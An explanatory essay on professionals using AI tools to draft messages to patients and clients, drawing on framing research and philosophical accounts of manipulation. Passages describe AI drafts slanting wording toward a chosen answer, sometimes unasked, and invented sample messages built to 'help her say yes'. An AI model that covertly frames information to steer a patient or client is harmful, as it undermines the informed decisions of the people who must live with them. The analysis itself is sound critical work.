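# AI-drafted messages to patients and clients: where framing becomes manipulation

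## Who writes the message, who sends it and who decides

Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers often write to patients and clients to explain choices, such as whether to have an operation, whether to settle a lawsuit or which pension to take. Many now have a large language model, software that generates text from written instructions, draft the message, which they approve or change before it goes out. Any wording frames a choice in some way, so even an accurate message can make one answer more likely. A professional can ask an AI tool for that effect in a few words, and the tool can also produce it without being asked. People disagree about when such wording stops being good explanation and becomes manipulation.

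The professional is the doctor, lawyer or adviser responsible for the message. The client, or patient in medicine, is the person who must make the decision and live with it. The AI tool's output is only a draft until the professional approves it.

Professionals usually know more than their clients about the decision at hand. A surgeon may have seen an operation go well and badly hundreds of times, while the patient will probably face it once. Clients usually can't check a lawyer's estimate of the odds at trial, which is partly why they need a lawyer. Because clients have to rely on what they read, the law and the professions' own codes require professionals to take care and to serve the client's interests, though the details vary by field.

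The professional may also gain from one of the client's possible answers. A lawyer who takes a percentage earns nothing unless the client recovers money, and an adviser who charges a yearly fee on investments loses it when the client moves the money elsewhere. This is a conflict of interest even if no one acts on it. An institution can have one too, since a hospital may earn a good deal from an operation that brings its salaried doctor nothing extra. People with such conflicts slanted letters long before AI, but AI drafting lets more parties influence the wording, including some the professional doesn't see.

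### How common AI drafting has become

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 19% of US physicians reported using AI to draft replies to patients' online portal messages, up from 9% in 2024. 30% reported using it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, only some of which are meant for patients. The survey's headline figure of 81% is much less useful here because it covers AI of any kind and includes doctors who were unsure what their practice offers.

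Lawyers seem to be further along in drafting messages with AI. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) covers a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by 8am, a company that sells software to law firms. In autumn 2025, 69% used general-purpose generative AI for work, and 58% of those users drafted correspondence with it, or about 40% of all respondents. Most respondents worked alone or in very small firms, some were paralegals, and "correspondence" presumably includes letters to opponents as well as to clients. Only 9% said their firm actively enforced a written AI policy. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), which covers a separate survey of 506 attorneys, also lists correspondence among the four most common uses of AI.

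AI use has risen sharply in British financial advice. According to Fidelity Adviser Solutions' *AI adoption accelerates across advice firms* (2026), 42% of advisers said in 2026 that their firm was using or introducing AI to personalise reports, up from 15% a year earlier. For suitability work, which means checking and explaining that a recommendation fits the client, the share rose from 11% to 40%. American figures are harder to reconcile. PLANADVISER's *70% of Advisers Already Use AI Tools, per Survey* reports that 73% of 783 advisers named client communication and follow-up among the areas where AI is most useful. InvestmentNews' *Financial advisors weigh AI upside against demand for human advice* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Morningstar in which only 25% used it for client communications. Both figures may be right, because the surveys were some months apart and advisers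 can find AI useful for a task without using it for that task.

These surveys count how many people use AI, but not how many letters asking a client to make a decision begin as AI drafts. That number is unknown, though the practice is clearly ordinary by now.

### From instruction to reader

Someone instructs the AI tool, the tool drafts a message, the professional reviews the draft, and the client reads what the professional sends.

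The professional may type the instruction on the spot, or someone else may have written a standing instruction that applies to every message. In *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring*, Snider (2026) described the standing instructions at Emory Healthcare, an American hospital system that receives about 8,000 requests for medical advice from patients a day. Emory uses software from Epic, a large vendor of medical records systems. A team of doctors, nurses and technical staff revised the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the patient's message. They deleted the line "Simply respond with a request that the patient schedule an appointment" and added an instruction to be empathetic and to write as a provider who is "well acquainted with the patient". Since 2025 the software has built each prompt from short pieces according to the type of message, so a question about changing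 a drug after a blood test brings in the instructions for both medication and results.

A standing instruction like the deleted line can tilt reply after reply towards a visit, without the nurse who approves the draft or the patient who reads it knowing that the instruction exists. The patient may need the appointment, but the clinic can also charge for it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which some physicians also found the drafts "overly focused on visits", though an instruction may or may not have been the cause there.

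Emory's team changed its prompt to get better replies. A vendor with a stake in the outcome could use the same access to serve its own interests, and one records company did something similar before generative AI arrived. The Department of Justice's press release *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (January 2020) reports that Practice Fusion admitted to a kickback scheme aimed at increasing opioid prescriptions. Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) explains that the company had taken nearly $1 million from an opioid maker to build an alert that prompted doctors to prescribe the maker's drugs. The parallel is partial because the alert appeared on doctors' screens and not in letters to patients, but the opioid maker still paid to influence what doctors read as they made decisions, and the doctors had no obvious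 way to tell.

The companies that develop the models set some limits on what employers and vendors may do. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes the operator, the business that builds a product on the model, from the user, the person typing into it. Claude should follow an operator's instructions much as an employee follows a manager's, even when no reasons are given, and should assume that the user may not be able to see those instructions. Operators may restrict or adjust the model's help but may not turn the model against users' basic interests.

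Under those roles, a hospital or its software vendor is the operator, the doctor is the user, and the patient is neither. Anthropic does ask the model to be honest and considerate towards other people and to care about their wellbeing, and it counts significant harm to third parties as a reason to disobey an operator. But its explicit ban on psychological manipulation at an operator's request protects "users", which here means the doctor. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company never to use system messages, its term for standing instructions of this sort, to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise does not bind a records vendor that builds its own product on an OpenAI model.

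The draft depends on the model as well as the instruction. When Emory moved to a newer model, GPT-5.1, in April 2026, drafts began to end more often with an invitation to continue the discussion and to include advice about what to do if symptoms got worse, though nobody at Emory had asked for either. The team wrote new instructions to stop both, so the tool now leaves out precautionary emergency advice unless an instruction calls for it. This decision about what patients read is defensible because Emory's policy is for staff to telephone patients whose symptoms need a closer look, but few of those patients will know that anyone made it.

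Staff then review the draft. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, the setting of *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation of a human-in-the-loop telemedicine communication support system*, they could send a suggested message unchanged, edit it or discard it, and most systems offer some version of that choice. Hu and colleagues report that clinicians in several of the first American pilots used only 12% to 20% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it. Those pilots mostly ran on GPT-4, a model several generations old, and better drafts presumably give a reviewer less reason to stop. Some designs force the reviewer to stop. For example, Emory's prompt has the model answer a question about symptoms or a diagnosis very briefly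 and then leave a marked gap for the clinician to fill.

The reviewer is not always the person who knows the client best, since at Emory nurses as well as doctors may work from the drafts. A second check is also unlikely. In the FCA's *Understanding financial advice market*, a survey of more than 4,100 firms by the UK's financial regulator, firms reported reviewing about 30% of files on new advice and about 20% of files on ongoing advice. For most letters, the professional is the only person who reads the text before the client does, and someone checking for errors can easily miss a sentence that is accurate but slanted.

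The client sees only the finished text, not the instruction, the earlier versions or the wordings that the professional rejected, and often does not know that AI was involved. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 16% of US adults said their healthcare providers had ever used AI in their care. A patient who reads a warm reply in the voice of someone who knows her well will naturally credit it to her doctor, and she then has to decide what to do.

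### Three invented cases

The people in these three cases are invented and the sums are round.

A surgeon recommends an operation to a patient. Of every 100 people who have it, 90 survive and 10 die. The surgeon asks an AI tool for a message that will "help her say yes". The surgeon may well be right that the operation is the patient's best chance, and may want only her recovery. But the surgeon has chosen the patient's answer before she has read the message. The request also leaves out what is likely to happen if she says no, which she needs to know.

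A lawyer has to write to a client about an offer. The client is claiming 100,000 and has a 50% chance of winning at trial. Going on will cost the client a further 15,000, win or lose. The other side offers 40,000 to settle now. The lawyer takes a third of whatever the client recovers. If the lawyer's third comes out of the full sum recovered and the client bears the costs, the money falls like this:

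| Outcome | Client ends up with | Lawyer receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the offer | 26,667 | 13,333 |
| Go to trial and win | 51,667 | 33,333 |
| Go to trial and lose | −15,000 | 0 |

A trial is worth 18,333 to the client on average, well below the 26,667 from settling. But the average isn't the only consideration, because a client may reasonably care about a public verdict or may be unable to survive a loss of 15,000. The lawyer's average fee from a trial is 16,667, which is 3,333 more than the fee from settling, but it comes later, may be nothing, and requires the work of a trial. So the fee could lead the lawyer to favor either option in the letter, depending mostly on what else the lawyer could do with those hours.

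In the last case, a 65-year-old with 200,000 in pension savings can choose between an annuity and an investment fund. With the annuity, an insurer takes the whole sum and pays 12,000 a year for life. Ignoring interest and inflation, the payments add up to 200,000 after sixteen years and eight months, when the client is 81. With the fund, the client can draw money as needed. The fund may grow, and whatever remains at death can go to the family, but it may also fall in value or run out. The adviser earns 1% of the fund each year, initially 2,000, but no such yearly fee on the annuity. These figures are close to everyday ones in Britain, where the FCA says a typical adviser's clients each have £250,000 in assets and bring in £2,000 in revenue. There, 69% of advice firms' clients come mainly for help with pensions and retirement.

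All three letters could steer the reader toward one choice without containing a false statement. The surgeon can write that 90 of 100 patients survive or that 10 of 100 die. The lawyer can describe the offer as 40,000 for certain or as 60,000 less than the claim. "An income for as long as you live" and "you hand over your savings and cannot get them back" are both true descriptions of the annuity. Which of these wordings help people make their own decision rather than pushing them into one?

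## Framing: how the same facts in other words change a choice

The surgeon's choice between "90 survive" and "10 die" is an example of equivalence framing, stating one figure in forms that people usually take to be logically the same. Emphasis framing influences a choice through what a message includes, puts first, repeats or gives an emotional tone. For example, the surgeon could open with the patient walking her dog again in the spring and leave the weeks of recovery for the last paragraph. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives the example of government aid to the poor, which a speaker can present as a humanitarian act or as a matter of public spending. Both descriptions are accurate, but they bring different reasons to mind, and a person who responds to them differently has made no logical error.

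Equivalence framing is more puzzling, because a choice shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent descriptions a person reads. Decision theorists call this requirement description invariance, and the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how easily people violate it.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked university students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. A group of 152 students chose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose Program A.

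Another 155 students read the same story with the programs described in terms of deaths. Under program C, 400 people would die. Under program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although C has the same outcome as A, and D the same odds as B. All four programs save 200 people on average, so the averages can't explain why most students chose the certain outcome in one version and the gamble in the other.

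Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. They proposed that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and that the wording can set that point. A reader who sees "saved" starts from 600 deaths and counts the lives saved, while a reader who sees "die" starts from no deaths and counts the lives lost. In both cases, each additional life has less effect than the one before, so saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, and losing 600 feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size.

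Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on these ideas by studying how 25 graduate students chose between sums of money. With their median estimates, the value v of a gain or loss x is:

- v(x) = x^0.88 for gains
- v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses

The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but the value function is enough to produce the reversal without that step.

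| Program | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: 200 saved for certain | 200^0.88 | 106 |
| B: one-third chance that 600 are saved | 1/3 × 600^0.88 | 93 |
| C: 400 die for certain | −2.25 × 400^0.88 | −439 |
| D: two-thirds chance that 600 die | 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) | −418 |

A has a higher value than B, and D, the smaller loss, has a higher value than C. The preference reverses because the value function is curved. With an exponent of 1 in place of 0.88, each pair would tie. The extra weight on losses doesn't cause the reversal, though people often sum up the disease problem by saying that losses loom larger than gains. The 2.25 multiplies both C and D, and without it they would be worth −195 and −186, in the same order. A later analysis of more than 600 estimates, which Kühberger cites, puts the weight of losses nearer to 1.96, which would also leave the order unchanged.

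The calculation is only an illustration, since it applies numbers from small bets to human lives. It also predicts that everyone will prefer A and D, but roughly a quarter of each group chose otherwise. Kühberger points out that prospect theory does not explain those choices.

Still, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) report in *Choices, Values, and Frames* that the effect persists even when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. When shown that their answers conflicted, people were puzzled. They wanted to be consistent, but even after rereading, they wanted the sure thing in one version and the gamble in the other. Kahneman and Tversky thought the effect was more like an optical illusion than a slip in arithmetic.

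### Surgery or radiation

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, tested how wording affects a medical decision. They asked 238 outpatients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some participants read the chances of living and others the chances of dying. The researchers also varied whether they named the two treatments.

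The figures, which Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, reproduce, were these for every 100 patients:

| | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just after treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Of the people who read only the "alive" figures, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read only the "dead" figures. The change in wording therefore moved about a quarter of respondents away from surgery. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to zero feels like a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%.

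The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients, so a surgeon who reviews an AI draft is no less susceptible to its wording than the patient. If "90 survive" makes the operation look good to the patient, the surgeon will probably think the sentence is fine.

Kahneman and Tversky concluded that a physician could influence a patient's decision "without distorting or suppressing information", and that this can happen by accident, without anyone noticing. They recommended framing a decision in more than one way to see whether the preference holds. A surgeon could do that with a draft in a few seconds by asking for the same paragraph in terms of deaths.

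But McNeil's participants were only imagining an illness. They had a page of figures and no doctor to question, and their answers had no consequences for them. How far do framing effects carry over to real health decisions?

### What later reviews found

Researchers have repeatedly found the effect in problems like the one about the disease. They often measure it with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Kühberger reports an estimate of 0.52 from a 2018 meta-analysis that corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and 0.60 from a replication project run by many laboratories. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries produced a similar estimate. An effect of 0.6 roughly equals raising the share of people who make a given choice from 36% to 64%.

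The evidence on health messages is much weaker. Much of it concerns goal framing, in which a message describes either the benefit of doing something or the harm of not doing it. *Framing of health information messages* gives the example of telling people that a cancer test will prolong their survival, or that going without the test will shorten it. Kühberger reports that earlier reviews found such wording had an effect of only about 0.10 on persuasion. He also cites a review of 24 randomized trials on cancer prevention and detection, in which messages about losses somewhat increased detection behavior in the short run, but neither wording changed attitudes or intentions.

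In their review of health messages for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2021) found little or no difference in behavior between gain and loss wording across 16 studies. The estimate was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.03. *The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity attitudes*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no clear overall difference in how much people exercised across eight studies with 1,110 participants, although messages about gains did better in the general population.

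Those results concern encouragement to do something, whereas the surgeon's 90 and 10 are positive and negative descriptions of a single fact. Akl and colleagues also looked at this kind of framing, and the average effect was again close to zero. As *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* summarizes their figures, the wording shifted people's hypothetical decisions by 0.07 across 11 studies, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.37. This is weak evidence for either side, because the interval includes no effect, a noticeable pull towards the positive wording and a smaller pull the other way. The studies are also old, since the search of Cochrane's register of trials ended in 2007. Akl and colleagues thought the unexplained differences between studies might mean that framing works under particular conditions that nobody had yet identified.

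Wording may change what people believe or feel more easily than what they do. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026) reports experiments in which negative wording made people think side effects were more likely in three of four invented cases. Kühberger describes a meta-analysis on food in which positive wording had a large effect on attitudes (0.82) but almost none on intentions (0.05).

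Like McNeil's participants, the surgeon's patient reads a figure and must choose between treatments, but she has more at stake, more time and a doctor to telephone. Some patients would probably answer differently if the message gave deaths, but no one can say with confidence how many. The share could be anywhere from very few to the quarter that McNeil found.

### Halving a small risk

Suppose that the surgeon also offers a drug to prevent blood clots after the operation. Without it, 2 patients in 100 get a clot. With it, 1 in 100 does. A draft can describe the benefit in two ways:

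- relative reduction: (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 50%, so the risk is "50% lower"
- absolute reduction: 2 in 100 − 1 in 100 = 1 in 100, so the drug spares "one person in 100"

A drug that lowers the risk of a clot from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100 can also be described as halving the risk. Both descriptions are correct, but they leave very different impressions. If 100 patients take the drug, 98 would have had no clot anyway, one gets a clot despite it, and one avoids a clot because of it.

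Relative and absolute risk reductions give the reader different information, so choosing between them is not equivalence framing. In equivalence framing, a reader who knows that 90 of 100 patients survive can work out that 10 die. A reader who knows only that a risk is 50% lower can't work out how many people benefit, because a fall from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100 and a fall from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 are both 50%. A reader who knows only that one fewer person in 100 is affected can't work out the relative reduction, which is 50% if the number fell from 2 to 1 but 2% if it fell from 50 to 49. Giving the starting and final risks, "from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100", lets the reader calculate both reductions.

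A draft can slant further by switching between the two measures. Say the drug also raises the risk of serious bleeding from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. The patient could read that the drug "halves the risk of a clot" and that serious bleeding affects "just one more patient in 100". A surgeon who checked each number would find nothing wrong. But the drug causes one serious bleed for every clot it prevents, and few patients would guess that from the message.

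### Do the two frames mean the same thing?

Even "90 survive" and "10 die" may not mean the same thing to readers. In *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, the psychologist David Mandel (2015) argues that researchers have taken the equivalence of such descriptions for granted. He calls their reasoning "proof by arithmetic": if exactly 200 of 600 people live, then exactly 400 die, so the two descriptions match. The proof fails if readers don't assume "exactly", and in ordinary speech people often don't. For example, someone who says she has 20 dollars for a taxi may have 25.

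Mandel gave people a version of the disease problem in which 600 people were at risk in a war-torn region, and asked how they had understood the number in the certain option. Of those asked, 64% had taken it to mean "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The standard answers make sense on the "at least" reading, because a program that saves at least 200 people may save more, while under one where at least 400 die, more may die. Only the people who reported an "at least" reading showed the framing effect.

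Mandel then completed the descriptions, so that readers learned what would happen to all 600 people. The share who read the number as "at least" that many fell to 24%, and the framing effect disappeared. Giving a reason for the number can also change how people read it. When he explained that only 200 doses of vaccine were available, 71% took "200 saved" to mean at most 200.

Yeo's *Framing effects from misleading implicatures* applies this to doctors. If patients read "10 die" as "at least 10 die", the doctor's choice of frame changes the information they get about the risk, which bears on whether their consent is informed. Mandel's results may apply less well here, because the participants read forecasts about people in danger. "Of every 100 people who have had this operation, 10 died" is a record of past patients and probably leaves less room for "at least".

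The findings themselves are also open to doubt. In an earlier experiment, Mandel had added the word "exactly" to the options. With the original wording, 58% chose the certain option when it was described in lives saved and 26% when it was described in deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, pointed out that this narrowing was not statistically significant. They reran the experiment with about 98 people in each group, compared with Mandel's 38, and found a strong framing effect despite "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using the word in a classroom version for years. Among 250 of his students, 63% chose to save 200 people for certain and only 25% chose to let 400 die. Mandel published a reply, but the larger samples are evidence against his specific claim that one added word removes the effect.

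Another objection is that he asked people to choose a program before asking how they had read the number. Yeo reports that Chick and colleagues suspected participants of picking whichever reading made their earlier choice look sensible. If so, the 64% may partly reflect how people justify a decision after making it. Yeo accepts that this weakens the evidence but thinks a reasonable suspicion is enough, because a doctor can avoid the problem by writing "exactly" or by using a mixed frame, which gives both sides of the outcome, as in "90 survive and 10 die".

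The mixed frame has better support than "exactly". DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested 1,697 American adults on four problems about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual incomplete wording, 23.8% chose the gamble when they read about gains and 47.5% when they read about losses. With both options fully described, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. Full descriptions more than halved the gap but did not close it. DeKay suggests that earlier researchers may have missed the remaining gap because they usually tested fewer than 100 people.

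DeKay's full descriptions still came in two versions, one saying that people "are saved" or "are not saved" and the other that they "die" or "do not die". The surgeon's mixed frame uses both "survive" and "die", so only their order can vary. Kühberger describes an experiment in which Druckman used a sentence like this and the usual lean towards one option disappeared. Yeo cites evidence that the order makes little difference.

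A reader can also learn something from a speaker's choice of frame. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) builds on earlier findings that speakers choose between equivalent descriptions according to what they are comparing the figure with, and that listeners infer this correctly. A surgeon who thinks 90 in 100 is a good result for this operation is more likely to mention survivors. A patient who feels reassured has then picked up the surgeon's opinion, which is useful to have. The paper's two experiments suggest that such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect, and that preventing them may prevent the effect.

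If that is right, responding to a frame can be reasonable. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* similarly argues that people who break a rule of rational choice in an artificial experiment won't necessarily decide badly in ordinary life. But the reliability of the patient's inference depends on the reason for the wording. When the surgeon has asked an AI tool to "help her say yes", the tool may write "90 survive" because that phrase is more persuasive. The patient will take it as a sign that her surgeon finds the odds encouraging, whether or not the surgeon does.

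### Most of a letter is emphasis

The argument over "exactly" concerns one sentence in the surgeon's message, and a mixed frame largely settles how to write it. The rest of the message has to explain the operation's purpose, what recovery involves, other treatments, and what is likely to happen if the patient declines. All of that involves choices of emphasis, and two versions that make different choices are not arithmetically equivalent.

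A draft based on McNeil's figures would favor radiation if it covered only the first year, with 100 patients alive just after treatment against 90 for surgery, and 77 against 68 a year later. It would favor surgery if it gave only the five-year result, when 34 patients were alive after surgery and 22 after radiation. Adding the number of deaths to each figure would not change which treatment the draft favored. Emphasis also mattered in the experiment by McNeil and colleagues, where all three groups liked surgery better when they saw life expectancy instead of the chances of being alive at particular times, and also when the researchers named the treatments.

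A surgeon accused of slanting a message by writing "90 of 100 patients survive" can at least reply that "10 of 100 die" means the same, and can print both. But a letter that opens with the patient's recovery and mentions the risk of death on the second page doesn't mean the same as one that opens with the risk, and the surgeon can't print both openings because one has to come first. The surgeon also has to leave some facts out, because a letter with every relevant fact would be too long for most patients to read.

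This makes slant harder to prove and to avoid. A critic can't point to a neutral version that the surgeon should have sent, because every version gives some facts the best position. Someone has to judge which facts deserve it, and the answer depends partly on the patient. If walking the dog again is what she cares about, mentioning it early helps her decide. But the AI tool may have taken that detail from her records because it would make her more favorable to the operation, and the sentence would be the same. A hospital could require every draft to give survival and death rates side by side, but a tool instructed to "help her say yes" could comply and still follow that instruction in the rest of the letter.

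## Manipulation: the rival definitions, and whether it needs a manipulator

Sending an accurate letter that an AI tool wrote to "help her say yes" may or may not be manipulation, depending on what manipulation is, and philosophers still disagree about that. In 2025 two of them, Robert Noggle and Shlomo Cohen, each published a book-length theory. Noggle thinks all manipulation has one thing in common, while Cohen thinks no exact definition is possible. *Manipulation*, by De Marco and Davies, introduces a debate between the two that the *Journal of Practical Ethics* plans to publish in September 2026. Four other authors are due to comment in March 2027.

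### Persuasion, coercion and deception

In rational persuasion, the surgeon gives the patient reasons that she can weigh. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines coercion as narrowing someone's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer wants. A surgeon who refused the patient any further treatment unless she agreed to the operation would be coercing her.

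Manipulation is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, but not every influence outside those two categories is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2018, revised 2026) gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. This isn't rational persuasion, because one day's clothes are little evidence of what someone is like the rest of the year. It isn't coercion either, and few people would call it manipulation.

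Deception means causing someone to believe something false, as the surgeon would by writing that nobody dies from the operation. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, rejects the common view that all manipulation is deceptive, because people often play on each other's emotions openly, sometimes with the other person's cooperation. If Cohen is right, a hospital that checked its AI drafts only for false statements would miss much manipulation.

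### Four versions of the surgeon's message

Suppose that the AI tool offers the surgeon four versions of the key passage, all of them accurate:

- Survival figure only: "Of every 100 people who have this operation, 90 survive."
- Both figures: "Of every 100 people who have this operation, 90 survive and 10 die."
- Frightening detail: both figures, followed by "Without it, your breathing will probably get worse. Some people with your condition have to sleep in a chair."
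- Warm tone: both figures, followed by "We have been through a lot together in six years. I would not let you down now."

Suppose also that, whichever version the surgeon sends, the only reason for choosing it is that it seems likeliest to get a yes.

### Influence that bypasses reason

Many people would say that manipulation works by bypassing a person's reasoning. The clearest example would be subliminal advertising as people usually imagine it, in which a message too brief to notice makes someone buy a drink, though real subliminal advertising probably doesn't work like that.

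It is hard to settle what "bypass" means. Read literally, the definition leaves out guilt trips and nagging, because the victims can still think perfectly well. But if any non-rational influence counts as bypassing, the definition covers far too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which don't seem manipulative even when they tell smokers nothing new. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of testimony. It is hardly manipulation when people accept what a credible source tells them without consciously weighing it, as they often do, and as the patient does when she believes her surgeon about the survival rate.

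On the literal reading, none of the four messages is manipulation, because the patient will read and think about any of them. On the loose reading, the message that gives only the survival figure is manipulation to the extent that she is moved by its wording rather than by the fact, and so is the warm message. The frightening message is harder to classify. Fear is an emotion, but the prospect of sleeping in a chair bears directly on her decision, and a person who felt nothing when reading about it would not reason any better.

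Some philosophers have therefore dropped the idea that manipulation bypasses reasoning. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator turns the victim's own reasoning against her, so that she fails to respond properly to her reasons. This fits the patient better, since she will probably think hard before she decides. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, accounts like this one have to specify which reasons count. These could be medical reasons, or whatever the patient cares about, even if her surgeon thinks it unwise.

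### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. They contrast a nutrition label, which openly helps people think, with a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level so that people will take it without thinking.

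They list framing among the methods, so giving only the survival figure is close to a textbook case. The patient sees the number but probably doesn't realize that the same fact would have felt different if stated in terms of deaths. Giving both figures hides nothing. The frightening message appeals to fear openly, and she can ask herself whether she is deciding out of fear. She can also see the warmth of the last message, but she will assume it is the surgeon's own. She can't easily find out that software wrote it after being asked to get her to say yes.

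Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, collects cases in which people manipulate others openly. In one, taken from Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. Janice may know exactly what he is doing, but she eventually feels so guilty that she cancels.

Klenk also objects that if a buyer sees through a car salesman's appeal to pride, the definition implies that no manipulation took place, although the salesman behaved exactly as he would have with a more gullible buyer. The definition also encourages governments to teach the public to spot manipulation instead of restraining the people who do it. Susser and colleagues can answer part of this by saying that the salesman attempted manipulation and failed, and blaming him for the attempt. Their answer to cases like Janice's is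 weaker. They suspect that people who openly use guilt are usually trying to conceal it and failing, which is hard to believe of a father who repeats himself for a whole weekend.

AI drafting also raises the question of what has to be hidden for influence to count as manipulation. Klenk observes that if hiding how the influence came about is enough, then any undisclosed AI-generated influence is manipulative. That can't be right, because it would make even the message with both figures manipulative.

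### Trickery and mistakes

In 1996 Noggle proposed that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something that matters less to the choice. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who leads Othello into false beliefs and groundless jealousy. In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle makes the broader claim that all ordinary manipulation induces mistakes.

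This account distinguishes between the surgeon's messages more finely than the others do, because it depends on whether the patient's resulting state of mind fits the facts. Giving only the survival figure is manipulation if the surgeon does it to make her more hopeful than ten deaths in 100 would justify. Her fear of ending up sleeping in a chair is not a mistake if many people in her condition do, but if very few do, a vivid sentence about it draws too much of her attention, even though the sentence is true. She is probably right to trust the surgeon's medical judgment, but it would be a mistake to take six years of kindness as evidence about the risk.

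Philosophers disagree about whether the influencer's own standard decides what counts as a mistake. Some ask whether the influencer thinks the resulting state of mind is faulty, others whether it really is. Janice's father thinks that she ought to feel guilty, so by his own standard he induces no mistake. Similarly, a surgeon who is convinced that any sensible patient would accept the operation may sincerely believe that "90 survive" gives the right impression. If the influencer's standard decides, a surgeon could avoid the charge of manipulation just by being confident enough.

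Nagging and peer pressure are also a problem for the view that manipulation works by causing mistakes, because they need not produce a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle answers that pressure works when people give in against their own better judgment, which is also a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen is among those who have questioned this. A parent who buys a nagging teenager a phone to get some peace may have made a sensible bargain.

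### Pressure

Other philosophers define manipulation mainly as pressure. The manipulator makes refusing worse for the victim, but not so bad that the victim has no real choice. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave a medical example in 1986. A physician makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best option but takes it to stay on good terms with the physician.

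Only the warm message comes close to this. "I would not let you down now" may leave the patient feeling that a refusal would let the surgeon down. The lawyer in the settlement case could do the same by mentioning how many evenings went into preparing for trial. The frightening message also describes a bad consequence of saying no, but the illness would cause it, not the surgeon.

Not all manipulation is pressure, because Iago manipulates Othello by deceiving him without pressuring him. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

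### Indifference to reasons

Klenk looks at what the manipulator fails to care about. On his definition, a person M aims to manipulate another person S if and only if:

- M wants S to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring it about; and
- M disregards whether the method reveals to S any reasons that S may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

He first called this carelessness, but later changed the word to indifference because manipulators often plan with great care. His best case is a website owner who has software test many designs and automatically install the one that sells most. The winning design may make a subscription very hard to cancel. The owner didn't care how the sales came about but never intended to trick anyone, so an account based on the intention to trick would miss the case.

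Asking an AI tool to "help her say yes" is much the same. The surgeon specifies the patient's answer and leaves the means to the software. Since the surgeon chose each message only for its effect, all four are manipulation on this view, even the one with both figures. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, accepts results of this kind. The philosopher Moti Gorin imagined a politician who gives voters good arguments only because good arguments will win the election, and Klenk thinks she is manipulating them. Many people would treat the politician as a counterexample. The voters have received real reasons that they can check for themselves, and the fault seems to lie in her character, not in what she did to them.

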